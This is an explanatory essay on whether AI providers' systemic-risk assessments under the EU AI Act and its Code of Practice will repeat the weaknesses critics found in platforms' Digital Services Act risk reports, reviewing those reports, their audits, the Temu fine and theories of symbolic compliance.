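# Will AI providers' systemic-risk assessments repeat the failures of the first Digital Services Act reports?

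## Two EU risk-assessment duties and the forecast that links them

Two European Union laws require technology companies to assess the dangers their own products pose to society. The 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) places this duty on the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places a similar duty on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both laws call these dangers "systemic risk", and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies under both.

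Large online platforms have assessed their own systemic risks every year since 2023 under the Digital Services Act, and critics have found their reports vague, too focused on procedure and short on evidence. AI companies have had a similar duty under the AI Act since August 2025. One forecast is that their reports will have the same flaws, because both laws require companies to judge their own products using terms that legislators left fairly open.

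### The cycle for platforms

Under Article 33 of the DSA, in the final text from the Council of the EU, the Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" when it has at least 45 million monthly active users in the Union, about a tenth of the population. The extra duties for very large services begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and end if the service stays below the threshold for a year.

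Article 34 then requires the company to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from how its service is designed, how it functions and how people use it. The company must do this at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must consider how the risks are influenced by its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), content moderation, advertising, terms and conditions, and data handling. It must keep the supporting documents for three years and give them to regulators on request. The resulting yearly document is the platform risk report.

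Once a company has found risks, Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The article lists many possible measures, such as redesigning an interface, testing a recommender system or verifying users' ages, and leaves the choice largely to the company.

Under Article 37, the company must also pay an independent auditor at least once a year to examine whether it has met its obligations. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous twelve months, and must give an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to set out how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or to justify not acting on them. Under the detailed audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, the auditor must have a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that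 no misstatement has gone undetected.

The cycle ends with publication under Article 42. An official memorandum in the register of the Council of the EU lists the reports on risk assessment and mitigation among the things the DSA requires these companies to publish. In the first round, publication came late. The Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023, according to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* (2024). The nineteen services concerned finished their assessments by the end of that summer. Outsiders then had to guess at the contents from the Commission's information requests and investigations, as Broughton Micova and Enstone (2024) pointed out in *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments*. The companies began to publish only in late November 2024, according to Sullivan (2025).

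### The cycle for AI models

The AI Act uses a threshold based on training computation, whereas the DSA's is based on user numbers. Article 51 applies the systemic-risk rules to any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because these can't be measured directly, the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has that figure. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

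Under the provision reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider (a company that places such a model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines include this route, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

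Four duties follow, and the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* (the institute, a non-profit, hosts the Act online) fits on a page:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
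- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The duty to evaluate has no real equivalent in the DSA. Article 34 does not require any tests. Article 35 lists testing algorithms as one possible mitigation among many, and Article 40 requires companies to explain how they test them if regulators ask. However, Article 55 of the AI Act does not require anything like the DSA's yearly audit.

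The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies most of the detail that these short duties leave out. The Code is voluntary. A provider may rely on it to show compliance until a European technical standard replaces it, and a provider that does not adopt it must satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting the relevant part, which is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* and calls for two documents.

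One is the Framework, a standing description of how the provider assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models. It sets out the provider's criteria for acceptable risk, including its risk tiers, which are capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. It also gives the provider's estimate of when its models will reach the next tier. The provider has to settle the Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market.

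The other is the Model Report, which normally covers one model. The provider sends it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A provider acting in good faith can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version. The report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and give the results of the relevant tests. Providers update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

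Under the launch rule behind both documents, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict the model, withhold it, or add safeguards and assess it again. This links the decision to the assessment more closely than the DSA normally does for platforms. The DSA's yearly assessment mostly covers a service that is already running, and only a critical new feature triggers an assessment before launch. But the signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable", so the strength of the link depends on those criteria.

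The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Special rules cover models that were already on the market by then, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties only on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

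### Two meanings of systemic risk

The DSA does not define "systemic risk". Article 34 refers to risks "stemming from the design or functioning" of a service and lists four groups: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

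The AI Act does define a systemic risk, in Article 3(65), as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, into the products other firms build on the model.

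A platform starts from a list of harms and asks what its service contributes to each, while an AI provider starts from what its model can do and asks which harms could follow. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make the most thorough comparison of the two laws in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, and argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Their main objection is to the word "specific" in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It could mean that the category of risk must be new with the most advanced models, but then almost nothing would qualify, since older models also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. It could also mean, very loosely, that the risk must come from some ability the advanced models happen to have, such as writing text. They reluctantly settle on a middle reading, under which a risk counts if the most advanced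 models make it significantly more likely or more severe than lesser models do.

That reading has odd results. Helping an attacker make a biological weapon qualifies as a systemic risk if the newest models help much more than older ones. False statements by chatbots may not qualify, because error rates tend to fall as models improve, even though many people may come to harm by believing them. The DSA lists large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but Hacker and colleagues have to argue that it qualifies under the AI Act, using mixed evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased.

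The Code narrows the scope further by requiring every signatory to assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are covered only if the provider identifies them of its own accord in a general search for further systemic risks.

The two regimes also overlap. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom explains that Recital 118 of the AI Act covers AI that a company builds into a very large platform. If the company has met its DSA duties on risk, it is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks outside the DSA emerge. Much of the assessment of a chatbot inside a search engine may therefore appear in a platform risk report, regardless of what happens to the Model Reports.

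### The forecast in four claims

In its general form the forecast says that AI providers will produce compliance documents: reports that describe procedures and assert conclusions without the evidence that would let a reader check them. To test it one has to break it up. The reports, it says, will

(a) reuse general wording, so that a passage about one model or one risk would serve equally well for another;

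(b) describe process (committees, policies, review steps) in the places where findings belong;

(c) give ratings, such as "low" or "acceptable", without the evidence behind them; and

(d) change no decision, so the company releases the same model on the same day with the same safeguards as it would have without an assessment.

These claims are largely independent. If a provider tests a new model carefully, reports every score and explains how each bears on the risk, then (a), (b) and (c) are false of its report. But (d) is still true if the company had fixed the launch date beforehand and would have kept to it whatever the scores. The reverse can also happen, as when a company delays a model for a month because of an alarming internal result and then reports the episode in two paragraphs of boilerplate. A single report might also do well on cyber offence, where the provider has test results,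 and fail on all four counts on discrimination.

Some of the claims also need to be applied with care. The Code allows a provider to refer to earlier reports and to cover several models in one Model Report, so repeated wording counts against a provider only where the models or the risks differ. Claim (b) is not a criticism of a Framework, because a Framework is meant to describe process. Claim (d) is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what the company would have done otherwise, and the best evidence on that usually stays inside the company. A delayed or cancelled release is a clue, but it can also have commercial causes.

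This form of the forecast combines criticism of the DSA with criticism of the AI Act. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, by the European digital-rights network EDRi, finds that evidence often does not support platforms' claims about risks and mitigations, and asks whether the assessments are "tick-box exercises". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticises the first round for lacking specifics on data, metrics and methods. In their survey of criticism of the AI Act, Hacker and colleagues report a charge of "risk theatre", meaning duties that look like strong safety governance while leaving it uncertain which risks count. The AI Act critics object to the law's concept of systemic risk, whereas the DSA critics object to reports that platforms have already written. The forecast that AI providers will write the same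 sort of report is therefore only an inference from the two together.

### Four positions

There are four positions on whether the failures will be repeated. The first expects repetition because the incentives that produced the platform risk reports are present again. The second expects improvement because technical evaluations give AI providers something concrete to report, the rules cover fewer firms, and the AI Office engages with those firms early. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter come close to this view. They called it "the best framework of its kind in the world", though they were judging their own work and said success depended on further steps by the Commission, including much more hiring. The third, a middle position, expects solid reports on weapons and cyber offence and weak ones on rights and society. It can draw on the gap that Hacker and colleagues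 found in the Code's list of risks, but they criticise which risks the Code names and do not predict the quality of reports. Defenders of free expression hold the fourth position, which is more a worry about power than a prediction about reports.

Shortly before the AI Act became law, *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024) argued that officials could use the Act's systemic-risk duty, like the DSA's, to press providers into suppressing particular views on contested subjects. The paper's first reason is that the duties are vague. Public security, public health and above all negative effects on "the society as a whole" can mean very different things to different people, and governments often invoke safety and health when they restrict speech. The second is that the enforcer, the Commission, is a political body, and the AI Office sits in the same directorate-general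 that enforces the DSA. As evidence that the Commission's political character matters, the paper cites a Politico report that the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton, had wanted investigations into X's handling of the Israel-Hamas conflict, and that they opened within weeks.

The Politico episode is suggestive at most. It shows that a politician wanted an investigation and got one, and Calvet-Bademunt and Barata leave aside whether the investigations had merit. They also wrote more than a year before the Code. Three of its four specified risks (weapons, loss of control and cyber offence) leave little room for disputes about political opinion. The fourth, harmful manipulation, leaves much more, as does the open-ended search for further risks to society. A constitutional version of the worry does not depend on any official acting in bad faith. I-CONnect's *Delegated powers, political choices*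 argues that both laws let companies and the Commission make political choices, such as what counts as harm to civic discourse, that the EU's legislature ought to make.

The repetition critics and the free-expression critics trace their fears to the same vagueness, but they want different things from the regulator. If the Commission sent back every bland report with instructions on what to find, it would do much to fix (a), (b) and (c), but it would also be exercising the discretion that Calvet-Bademunt and Barata fear. Their argument also complicates (d), because an assessment would have changed a decision even if the change was that a provider, fearing a fine, trained its model to avoid discussing a contested war.

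## What the platforms' risk reports contained

According to *DSA risk assessment reports*, a guide from the DSA Observatory (Albert, 2024), nineteen of the 25 designated services published their first risk reports in late 2024. Most of the reports covered the year to August 2023 and were already over a year old. The reports from TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X were about 90 pages each, while LinkedIn's was under 40 and Snapchat's was over 200. TikTok and X redacted some passages. Most other companies published without visible redactions, which Albert thought could mean either that they valued openness or that the reports contained little worth hiding.

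The companies published another set in November 2025, and the 2026 set was out by 1 December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to search them. The five main reviews deal with the assessments of 2023 to 2025:

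- The Knight-Georgetown Institute, at Georgetown University, reviewed the nineteen services' first reports and audits in May 2025. It asked how they dealt with platform design, and what data, metrics and methods they used.
- The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) concentrates on Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The coalition looked for useful practices, attention to design, claims that a reader could verify, and real consultation.
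- ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, from March 2026, is the work of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law in The Hague. ECNL read three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It looked only at fundamental rights, and judged the reports by recommendations it had written with the digital-rights group Access Now.
- The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026), in *From First to Second Iteration*, graded the second published set on elections and civic discourse. They covered seven services and used four benchmarks.
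- Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared how social media platforms rated their risks in the first two rounds. She works at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin.

Three of the five reviews come from campaigning organisations and are not fully independent of one another. ECNL belongs to the Coordination Group and contributed its own reading of the first round to that group's analysis. Almost all the detail in the reviews concerns social media and Google. The reviewers' agreement is therefore good evidence about half a dozen companies, but much weaker evidence about marketplaces, app stores and Wikipedia.

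### Ratings without reasons

Most of the platforms rate their risks in roughly the same way. They first estimate the inherent risk, which is how likely and how severe a harm would be without safeguards. They then grade the residual risk, which is what remains after accounting for their safeguards.

TikTok's 2025 report has the least-explained grade that ECNL found, a "Medium" for residual risk to fundamental rights. TikTok listed the five rights it considered most relevant, but did not explain how it had chosen them, what harm its service did to each, or how likely and severe that harm was. Because one grade covers all the rights together, readers can't tell which of them TikTok thought was most at risk.

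X explained more of its method. It called inherent risk "a function of probability and severity" and sorted residual risks into three tiers, with critical and high risks in the first, medium risks in the second, and low or negligible risks in the third. But it gave no thresholds for any of them, as ECNL pointed out, and without thresholds the tiers only rename the grades.

The grades can't be compared between companies either. Watolla found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale. The criteria also differed, with X judging severity by scope, scale and whether the harm could be put right, and Meta by scope, the nature of the harm and who suffered it.

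Her figures for Facebook's 2024 report show how much a rating can leave out. Meta rated the inherent risk at tier 5 for child sexual abuse material, tier 4 for hate speech and tier 2 for intellectual property infringement. After accounting for safeguards, it rated all three at tier 2. The equal final ratings may be accurate, since a company has good reason to put most of its effort into the worst material. But Meta didn't give separate estimates of probability and severity, so nobody outside the company can check.

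### Figures that do not support the claims

Some companies did give numbers, but these often didn't measure what the companies used them to show. X reported that between July 2024 and June 2025, users appealed against about 2% of the labels it uses to restrict a post's reach, and that it overturned its decision in 1% of those appeals. X took this to indicate accuracy of roughly 99%.

ECNL objects that the label is only one of X's tools, so the figure can't show that X is good at limiting illegal content in general. The inference also fails for the label itself. Out of every 100,000 labelled posts, users would have appealed about 2,000 times and X would have reversed itself about 20 times. The figures don't show whether X labelled the other 98,000 posts correctly. If it had labelled 10,000 of those wrongly, its accuracy would have been about 90%, but the appeal figures would have been the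 same. X also decided the appeals, so the 1% reversal rate partly reflects how willing it was to overturn its own decisions. The calculation also leaves out posts that X should have labelled but missed.

In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints from users about its moderation and reversed 247,357 decisions, or 51%. Over the same months, TikTok received more than 3 million complaints and restored about 1.3 million items, or 43%, while reporting over 98% accuracy for its automated moderation. Both companies published these figures in separate transparency reports, which the DSA also requires. ECNL found no serious discussion of them in either company's risk report.

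ECNL treats each reversal as an error, but YouTube's figure needs the same caution as X's. People mostly complain about decisions they think are wrong, so 51% is not YouTube's error rate across all its decisions. TikTok's 98% and 43% could both be correct if users contest only a small share of removals. ECNL concedes that it doesn't know how many of the contested decisions were automated. Still, a quarter of a million reversals in six months are directly relevant to freedom of expression, which Article 34 requires YouTube to assess, and YouTube was in the best position to explain them.

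TikTok relied on a weaker figure, the number of items it removed before anyone reported them. ECNL cites ten pages of the 2025 report on which TikTok called its rate of proactive removals a positive sign of effectiveness. A large number of removals could mean that the system works well or that the platform carries a lot of illegal material. Telling which requires knowing how much illegal material there was, how much TikTok missed, and how many removals were mistakes.

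In the first round of reports, the Knight-Georgetown Institute found no new information on the platforms' risks or on whether their safeguards worked. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group found that most of the data was already public, and concluded that much of the content did not come from new assessments. It says the companies excused the missing data by arguing that it is sensitive, because it could reveal trade secrets or help bad actors, and that the DSA does not explicitly require them to supply it.

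The coalition has a practical answer to the first excuse. A company that won't publish the exact weight its recommender system gives each signal could publish which quarter of the range the weight falls in. Its answer to the second is weaker, because the coalition cites the DSA's general aim of building users' trust and no specific duty to publish the evidence.

### Repeated wording, process and missing subjects

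Meta's reports are the best evidence of reused text. ECNL quotes the passages on how content moderation can go wrong from the 2025 Facebook and Instagram reports, and they match almost word for word. Both list problems such as "over-enforcement of non-policy-violating content" and the language limits of human reviewers, but neither states how often these problems occurred. Liberties and the Partnership also call the two reports near-identical, and add that Meta did not meaningfully address Instagram's political influencers or its young users. Some overlap is reasonable because Meta owns both services, but one would expect the reports to differ on those two subjects.

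In many places, the reports also describe a process instead of giving a finding. YouTube said it had reviewed its list of risks against every article of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but gave no details of the review. Facebook referred to Meta's wider human-rights work without summarising the results. TikTok mentioned that it had taken part in RightsCon, a digital-rights conference, but did not say what it had learned there. The first half of the Search section in Google's first report described general social-responsibility measures, and the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group could not see how they related to the DSA.

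The most common complaint is that companies wrote mainly about what users post, although Article 34 names platform design as a source of risk. Knight-Georgetown Institute researchers noted that Snap's seven pages on physical and mental well-being dealt largely with harmful content. Those pages did not consider disappearing messages, Snap Map or Quick Add, a feature that can recommend adults to minors. X acknowledged that heavy use of social media may lead to depression and self-harm, but the safeguard it offered was a rule against users promoting suicide or self-harm, which does little to reduce heavy use.

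Watolla finds the same habit in how X defined its risks in 2024. X described "bad actors" who misuse its service as they misuse others, and offline dangers that spread to it. By this description, most of the responsibility lies outside the company.

YouTube did better, acknowledging that its design might encourage behavioural addiction in children. It listed its countermeasures: "Take a Break" notices, bedtime reminders, and autoplay switched off for supervised accounts. Neither its report nor its audit explained whether any of these worked. TikTok offered a screen-time tool for the same purpose and also reported no results. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, documents from US litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to have little effect.

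### What changed from round to round

Most of the first reports had no separate section on fundamental rights and discussed them across other chapters. By the third round, every platform in ECNL's sample except YouTube had a separate section. The reports had also become better organised and easier to read, and companies more often admitted that a safeguard such as automated moderation can itself damage rights.

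ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the content. None of the reports analysed that damage rigorously, covered the full range of Charter rights, or properly assessed how the platform's own data collection affects privacy. None dealt systematically with differences between countries and languages. X, for example, had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

Liberties and the Partnership used a five-point scale running from "very weak" to "very strong". Their grades for the reports published in November 2025 were:

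| Company | Design as a source of risk | Breadth on civic discourse | Evidence that safeguards work | Governance and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No grade is higher than "limited", the middle of the scale. The grades come from two groups that had already published their own view of what a good assessment would contain. Another reader might grade X higher, since the groups found its report clear and well structured. The groups did not publish first-round grades on the same scale, so readers can't measure the change. The third column of grades depends least on opinion, because the groups looked for baseline figures, measurable outcomes and reasons for choosing one safeguard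 over another, and found none at any company.

### Whether the assessments changed any decisions

A published report rarely shows whether an assessment affected what the company did, but later changes at X and Meta offer some evidence. In its 2023 report, X listed the block button among its protections against gender-based violence. In 2024 it changed the feature so that blocked accounts could still read a user's public posts. Meta's 2024 reports cited its work with LGBT groups on hate speech and harassment, and in January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group wants both companies to show what assessment, if any, these changes were based on.

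Meta did give the Commission a risk assessment of a related change, its plan to replace fact-checking with notes written by users, according to Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*. So the duty to assess extended to a decision made at the top of the company, though nothing public suggests that the assessment changed the plan.

The clearest reversal came under pressure from the Commission. Albert recalls that TikTok withdrew a rewards programme in its TikTok Lite app from the EU after the Commission opened proceedings against the company for launching it without the assessment that the DSA requires for critical new features.

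### What the audits checked and missed

The yearly audit should catch an empty assessment, since auditors such as EY and Deloitte can see internal data that outside researchers can't. They used this access well when auditing the DSA's more factual duties. Sullivan writes that every audit checked the company's transparency reporting, and that several recommended changes to make the figures complete and reliable.

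Auditors had much more trouble with the risk assessments. They normally test a company against criteria set by someone else, but the Commission had left such criteria out of its audit rules. In practice, the company often wrote its own interpretation of the DSA's requirements, which the auditor accepted and used to check the company. Such an audit can confirm that a company followed its own method, but not that the method was good.

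The results varied with the auditor as well as with the company. Wikipedia was the only service to receive no negative conclusions, but its auditor remarked that the faults in its risk mitigation might have justified one if there had been an established audit practice. Bing's auditor gave a positive opinion with comments, although Bing had not formally mapped its safeguards to the categories in the law.

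Most auditors declined to give an opinion on a company's risk assessment if the Commission was already investigating it, though X's auditor was the exception. The audits therefore provided the least information about the assessments that most concerned the regulator. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the audits also largely overlooked platform design. Companies could also reject their auditors' advice, as X did when it dismissed recommendations about minors, arguing that few of its account holders are minors.

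### The case for the companies

Sullivan, who heads the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a body of technology companies, gives the fullest defence of the reports. The Commission published no method for the assessments, despite requests from industry and civil society, so companies and auditors had to invent the process. They were also writing for a regulator, and litigants and campaigners would later read the documents, so their lawyers had strong reason to leave out anything the law did not require.

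He thinks critics have overlooked useful material. Apple's account of how its App Store works for users and developers explains things that few customers would otherwise know. LinkedIn borrowed a model from environmental impact assessment and judged severity partly by which wider systems a risk would affect: geographic, political, security, environmental, societal or personal well-being. This is a serious attempt to define "systemic", which most companies did not try to do. Liberties and the Partnership also credit LinkedIn for asking whether its design could make harm worse. But LinkedIn largely concluded that its professional character keeps the risk down, and they found little evidence for its safeguards.

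Even critics initially accepted the first round as a "learning exercise", a view the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group attributes to a senior Commission official, among others. That excuse has become less convincing because, by the third round, companies were presenting their assessments better but still not supporting them.

The lack of guidance is a better excuse, and ECNL itself doubts that the reports will improve without it. Elections provide a partial test, because in April 2024 the Commission published guidelines on reducing risks to them. When Sullivan wrote, elections were the only such subject with guidelines. These recommend safeguards but do not prescribe a way of measuring risk. The second published set of reports came out well after the guidelines, and it still earned the grades in the table on elections. This suggests that telling companies what to do about a risk will not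 by itself get them to show evidence.

Albert noted that it was unclear whether the public reports matched the versions the Commission received, so some of the missing evidence may be in the confidential versions.

### The regulators' response

On the day in 2023 when the first companies submitted their assessments, over a year before publication, the Mozilla Foundation warned regulators to watch for the gap between "meaningful compliance and compliance theatre". Mozilla was concerned that companies were identifying their own risks with no clear guidance on metrics, methods or data.

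Mozilla's warning of "theatre" has held up well. Later reviewers found that metrics and methods were missing, and some used similar terms, with Liberties and the Partnership fearing a "compliance ritual". But the warning was easy to get right because Mozilla did not say what would have proved it wrong. "Theatre" also implies that little happens behind the scenes, which outsiders can't establish from the public versions of the reports. Mozilla asked the Commission to stay vigilant, and the Commission's record on that is mixed.

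Each year the European Board for Digital Services, in which the national regulators sit, must publish a report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent risks and on best practices for reducing them. The first edition, in 2025, was the first official response. It listed risks and safeguards that companies and outside groups had described, and carried a disclaimer that it was neither guidance nor an evaluation of anyone's compliance. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, concluded that regulators still depended on companies to flag problems.

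Liberties and the Partnership worry that companies will take the Board's restraint as a sign that small procedural improvements are enough. Watolla complains that the Board neither traced its claims to particular sources nor compared how prominent each risk was on different services. She also accuses it of covering only harms that have already happened, but the sentence she quotes seems to mean that the Board was not claiming any risk had materialised. A second edition followed in July 2026, according to Civility Bureau's *Towards Continuous Intelligence on Online Risks* (2026).

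The Commission's own enforcement has been stronger. It opened proceedings against Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, in October 2024 and reached preliminary findings in July 2025. On 28 May 2026 it fined the company €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said that risk assessments "are not box‐ticking exercises". The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in the 2024 assessment. Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce rather than evidence about its own service, had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods, and had not properly examined how its recommender systems and influencer promotion could spread them.

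The first and third faults match what reviewers had found in social media platforms' reports, and in this case the regulator had the company's reports and its answers to formal questions. This makes it harder to assume that every thin public report has a solid confidential one behind it. It also weakens the argument that the law requires no evidence, at least as the regulator reads it.

The second fault was easier to prove than most would be, because the products could be tested. An independent organisation bought products on Temu for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys also posed safety risks, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Risks to civic discourse can't be tested this way, so the Commission would find it much harder to show that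 a company had underestimated them.

Temu called the fine disproportionate. It objected that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems, according to NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million*. The objection has some merit, because nineteen months passed between the opening of proceedings and the fine.

This was the second fine under the DSA and the largest up to then, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu 200 million under the DSA*. X received the first, of €120 million, in December 2025. The Commission's 2024 preliminary findings against X covered its verified accounts, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, but not its risk assessment. Sullivan took this as a sign that the Commission prefers to pursue breaches that are easy to verify.

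Other cases over risk management have not ended in fines. AliExpress gave binding commitments in June 2025 and now has a monitoring trustee, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). The Commission opened proceedings against Shein in February 2026 over illegal products, features that may encourage compulsive use, and the transparency of its recommender systems. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, discusses scrutiny of risk assessments over children's safety and addictive design.

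On 26 October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its risk assessment. The company promised a risk analysis specific to its own platform, "reliable metrics" for whether its safeguards work, and a study of whether its recommender systems help to spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Three weeks later the Commission issued a second set of preliminary findings, this time about the safeguards themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. Temu has four months from October to produce an interim assessment, which will be the first the Commission has seen from a company already fined over an inadequate one.

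## Why AI providers' reports might go the same way

The strongest argument that AI providers will repeat the platforms' failures is that platforms wrote thin reports because of the conditions the law created, rather than anything particular to social media. The AI Act creates similar conditions, so AI providers are likely to write similar reports. The argument rests mainly on five conditions: undefined standards that the company fills in, legal exposure that rewards defensive drafting, work led by compliance staff, templates shared between companies, and thresholds that each company chooses for itself.

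### Where the theory comes from

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, developed the underlying theory before either law existed. She studied how US employers responded to civil rights legislation that banned discrimination but did not spell out what an employer had to do. Employers wrote equal-opportunity policies and set up complaint procedures and special offices. These signalled respect for the law whether or not they changed who got hired, and judges gradually came to accept them as evidence of compliance. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. Edelman called its last stage, in which regulated organisations end up shaping what the law requires of them, "legal endogeneity". Her theory is the best supported of the group because it draws on surveys of employers and many court decisions, though the evidence comes from American workplaces.

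The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman found something similar in privacy law. Privacy staff at technology companies wrote policies and procedures that engineers and product designers treated as a formality. Because his evidence comes largely from interviews, it can show how this happens but not how often.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, explains why outside checks may not help. He argues that organisations facing outside audits build systems that are easy to audit, and that auditors then examine those systems more than the work itself. He also describes "secondary risk management", in which an organisation worries mainly about being blamed for managing risk badly. For example, a business asks whether news of child labour would hurt its brand instead of whether it should employ children. Power's work is mostly conceptual and does not measure outcomes. The DSA audits fit his argument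 well, since auditors often checked a company against its own reading of the law.

Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, applies these ideas to the DSA. She lists the features that earlier research links to "cosmetic compliance", all of which the DSA has: requirements for procedures rather than results, vague wording, guidance from many sources, and little visibility for outsiders. Her evidence is the text of the law, research on other fields, and public statements by companies and consultants. In a second article, *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* (2025), she pointed to early signs in the first platform reports, which tended to blame "bad actors" and to present existing safety measures as responses to risk. She thought it too soon to say how widespread these practices would become. Later reviews have strengthened her case by finding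 that the reports' presentation improved without any improvement in their evidence.

### Undefined standards

Article 34 of the DSA does not define civic discourse, public security or many of the other terms it uses. Griffin writes that a company must pick a few risks from an almost unlimited number, decide how to define and measure each one, and then choose a response. At every step, some options cost less than others. To take a hypothetical example, a company might present tools it built to hide content that advertisers dislike as protection for children. That choice could serve the company without clearly breaking the law.

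The AI Act defines systemic risk, but Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the definition clarifies very little. The computation threshold and the comparison with the "most advanced" models determine which models the rules cover, but not which harms the law aims to prevent. The point of comparison also changes whenever a better model appears.

Carey, of Stockholm University, thinks the Act has written scientific uncertainty into law instead of resolving it. He gives the example of EU rules on fishing nets, which let small fish escape in order to protect stocks. Soon after the law had fixed this approach in place, scientists questioned catching the larger fish, since the small ones left behind were less likely to produce large offspring. Carey considers the science of AI's harms even less settled.

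Since the providers have most of the expertise, he expects them to fill the gap and to favour risks they can quantify and model. He notes that a draft of the Code had already moved fundamental rights to a list of risks for "potential consideration". He also objects that the providers helped draft the rules that would bind them.

Carey's argument is theoretical. He wrote about the Act and drafts of the Code and examined no company's assessments. The final Code did keep rights off its list of specified risks, as he feared, but independent experts led the drafting and set out in some detail what a Model Report must contain. His prediction also differs from the general forecast. If providers come to focus on what they can measure, their reports should cover those subjects at length, and the problem will be the subjects they leave out.

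The charge of "risk theatre" rests on much the same material. Hacker and colleagues summarise it in one sentence of a literature review, citing a 2025 paper by Theodoros Karathanasis on how the AI Act and the DSA interact, and an article on central banks and climate risk whose first author is Carè. The name looks like a slip for Carey, who does write that the concept "merely gives the appearance of regulatory action". "Risk theatre" is a useful label for Carey's argument but adds little evidence to it.

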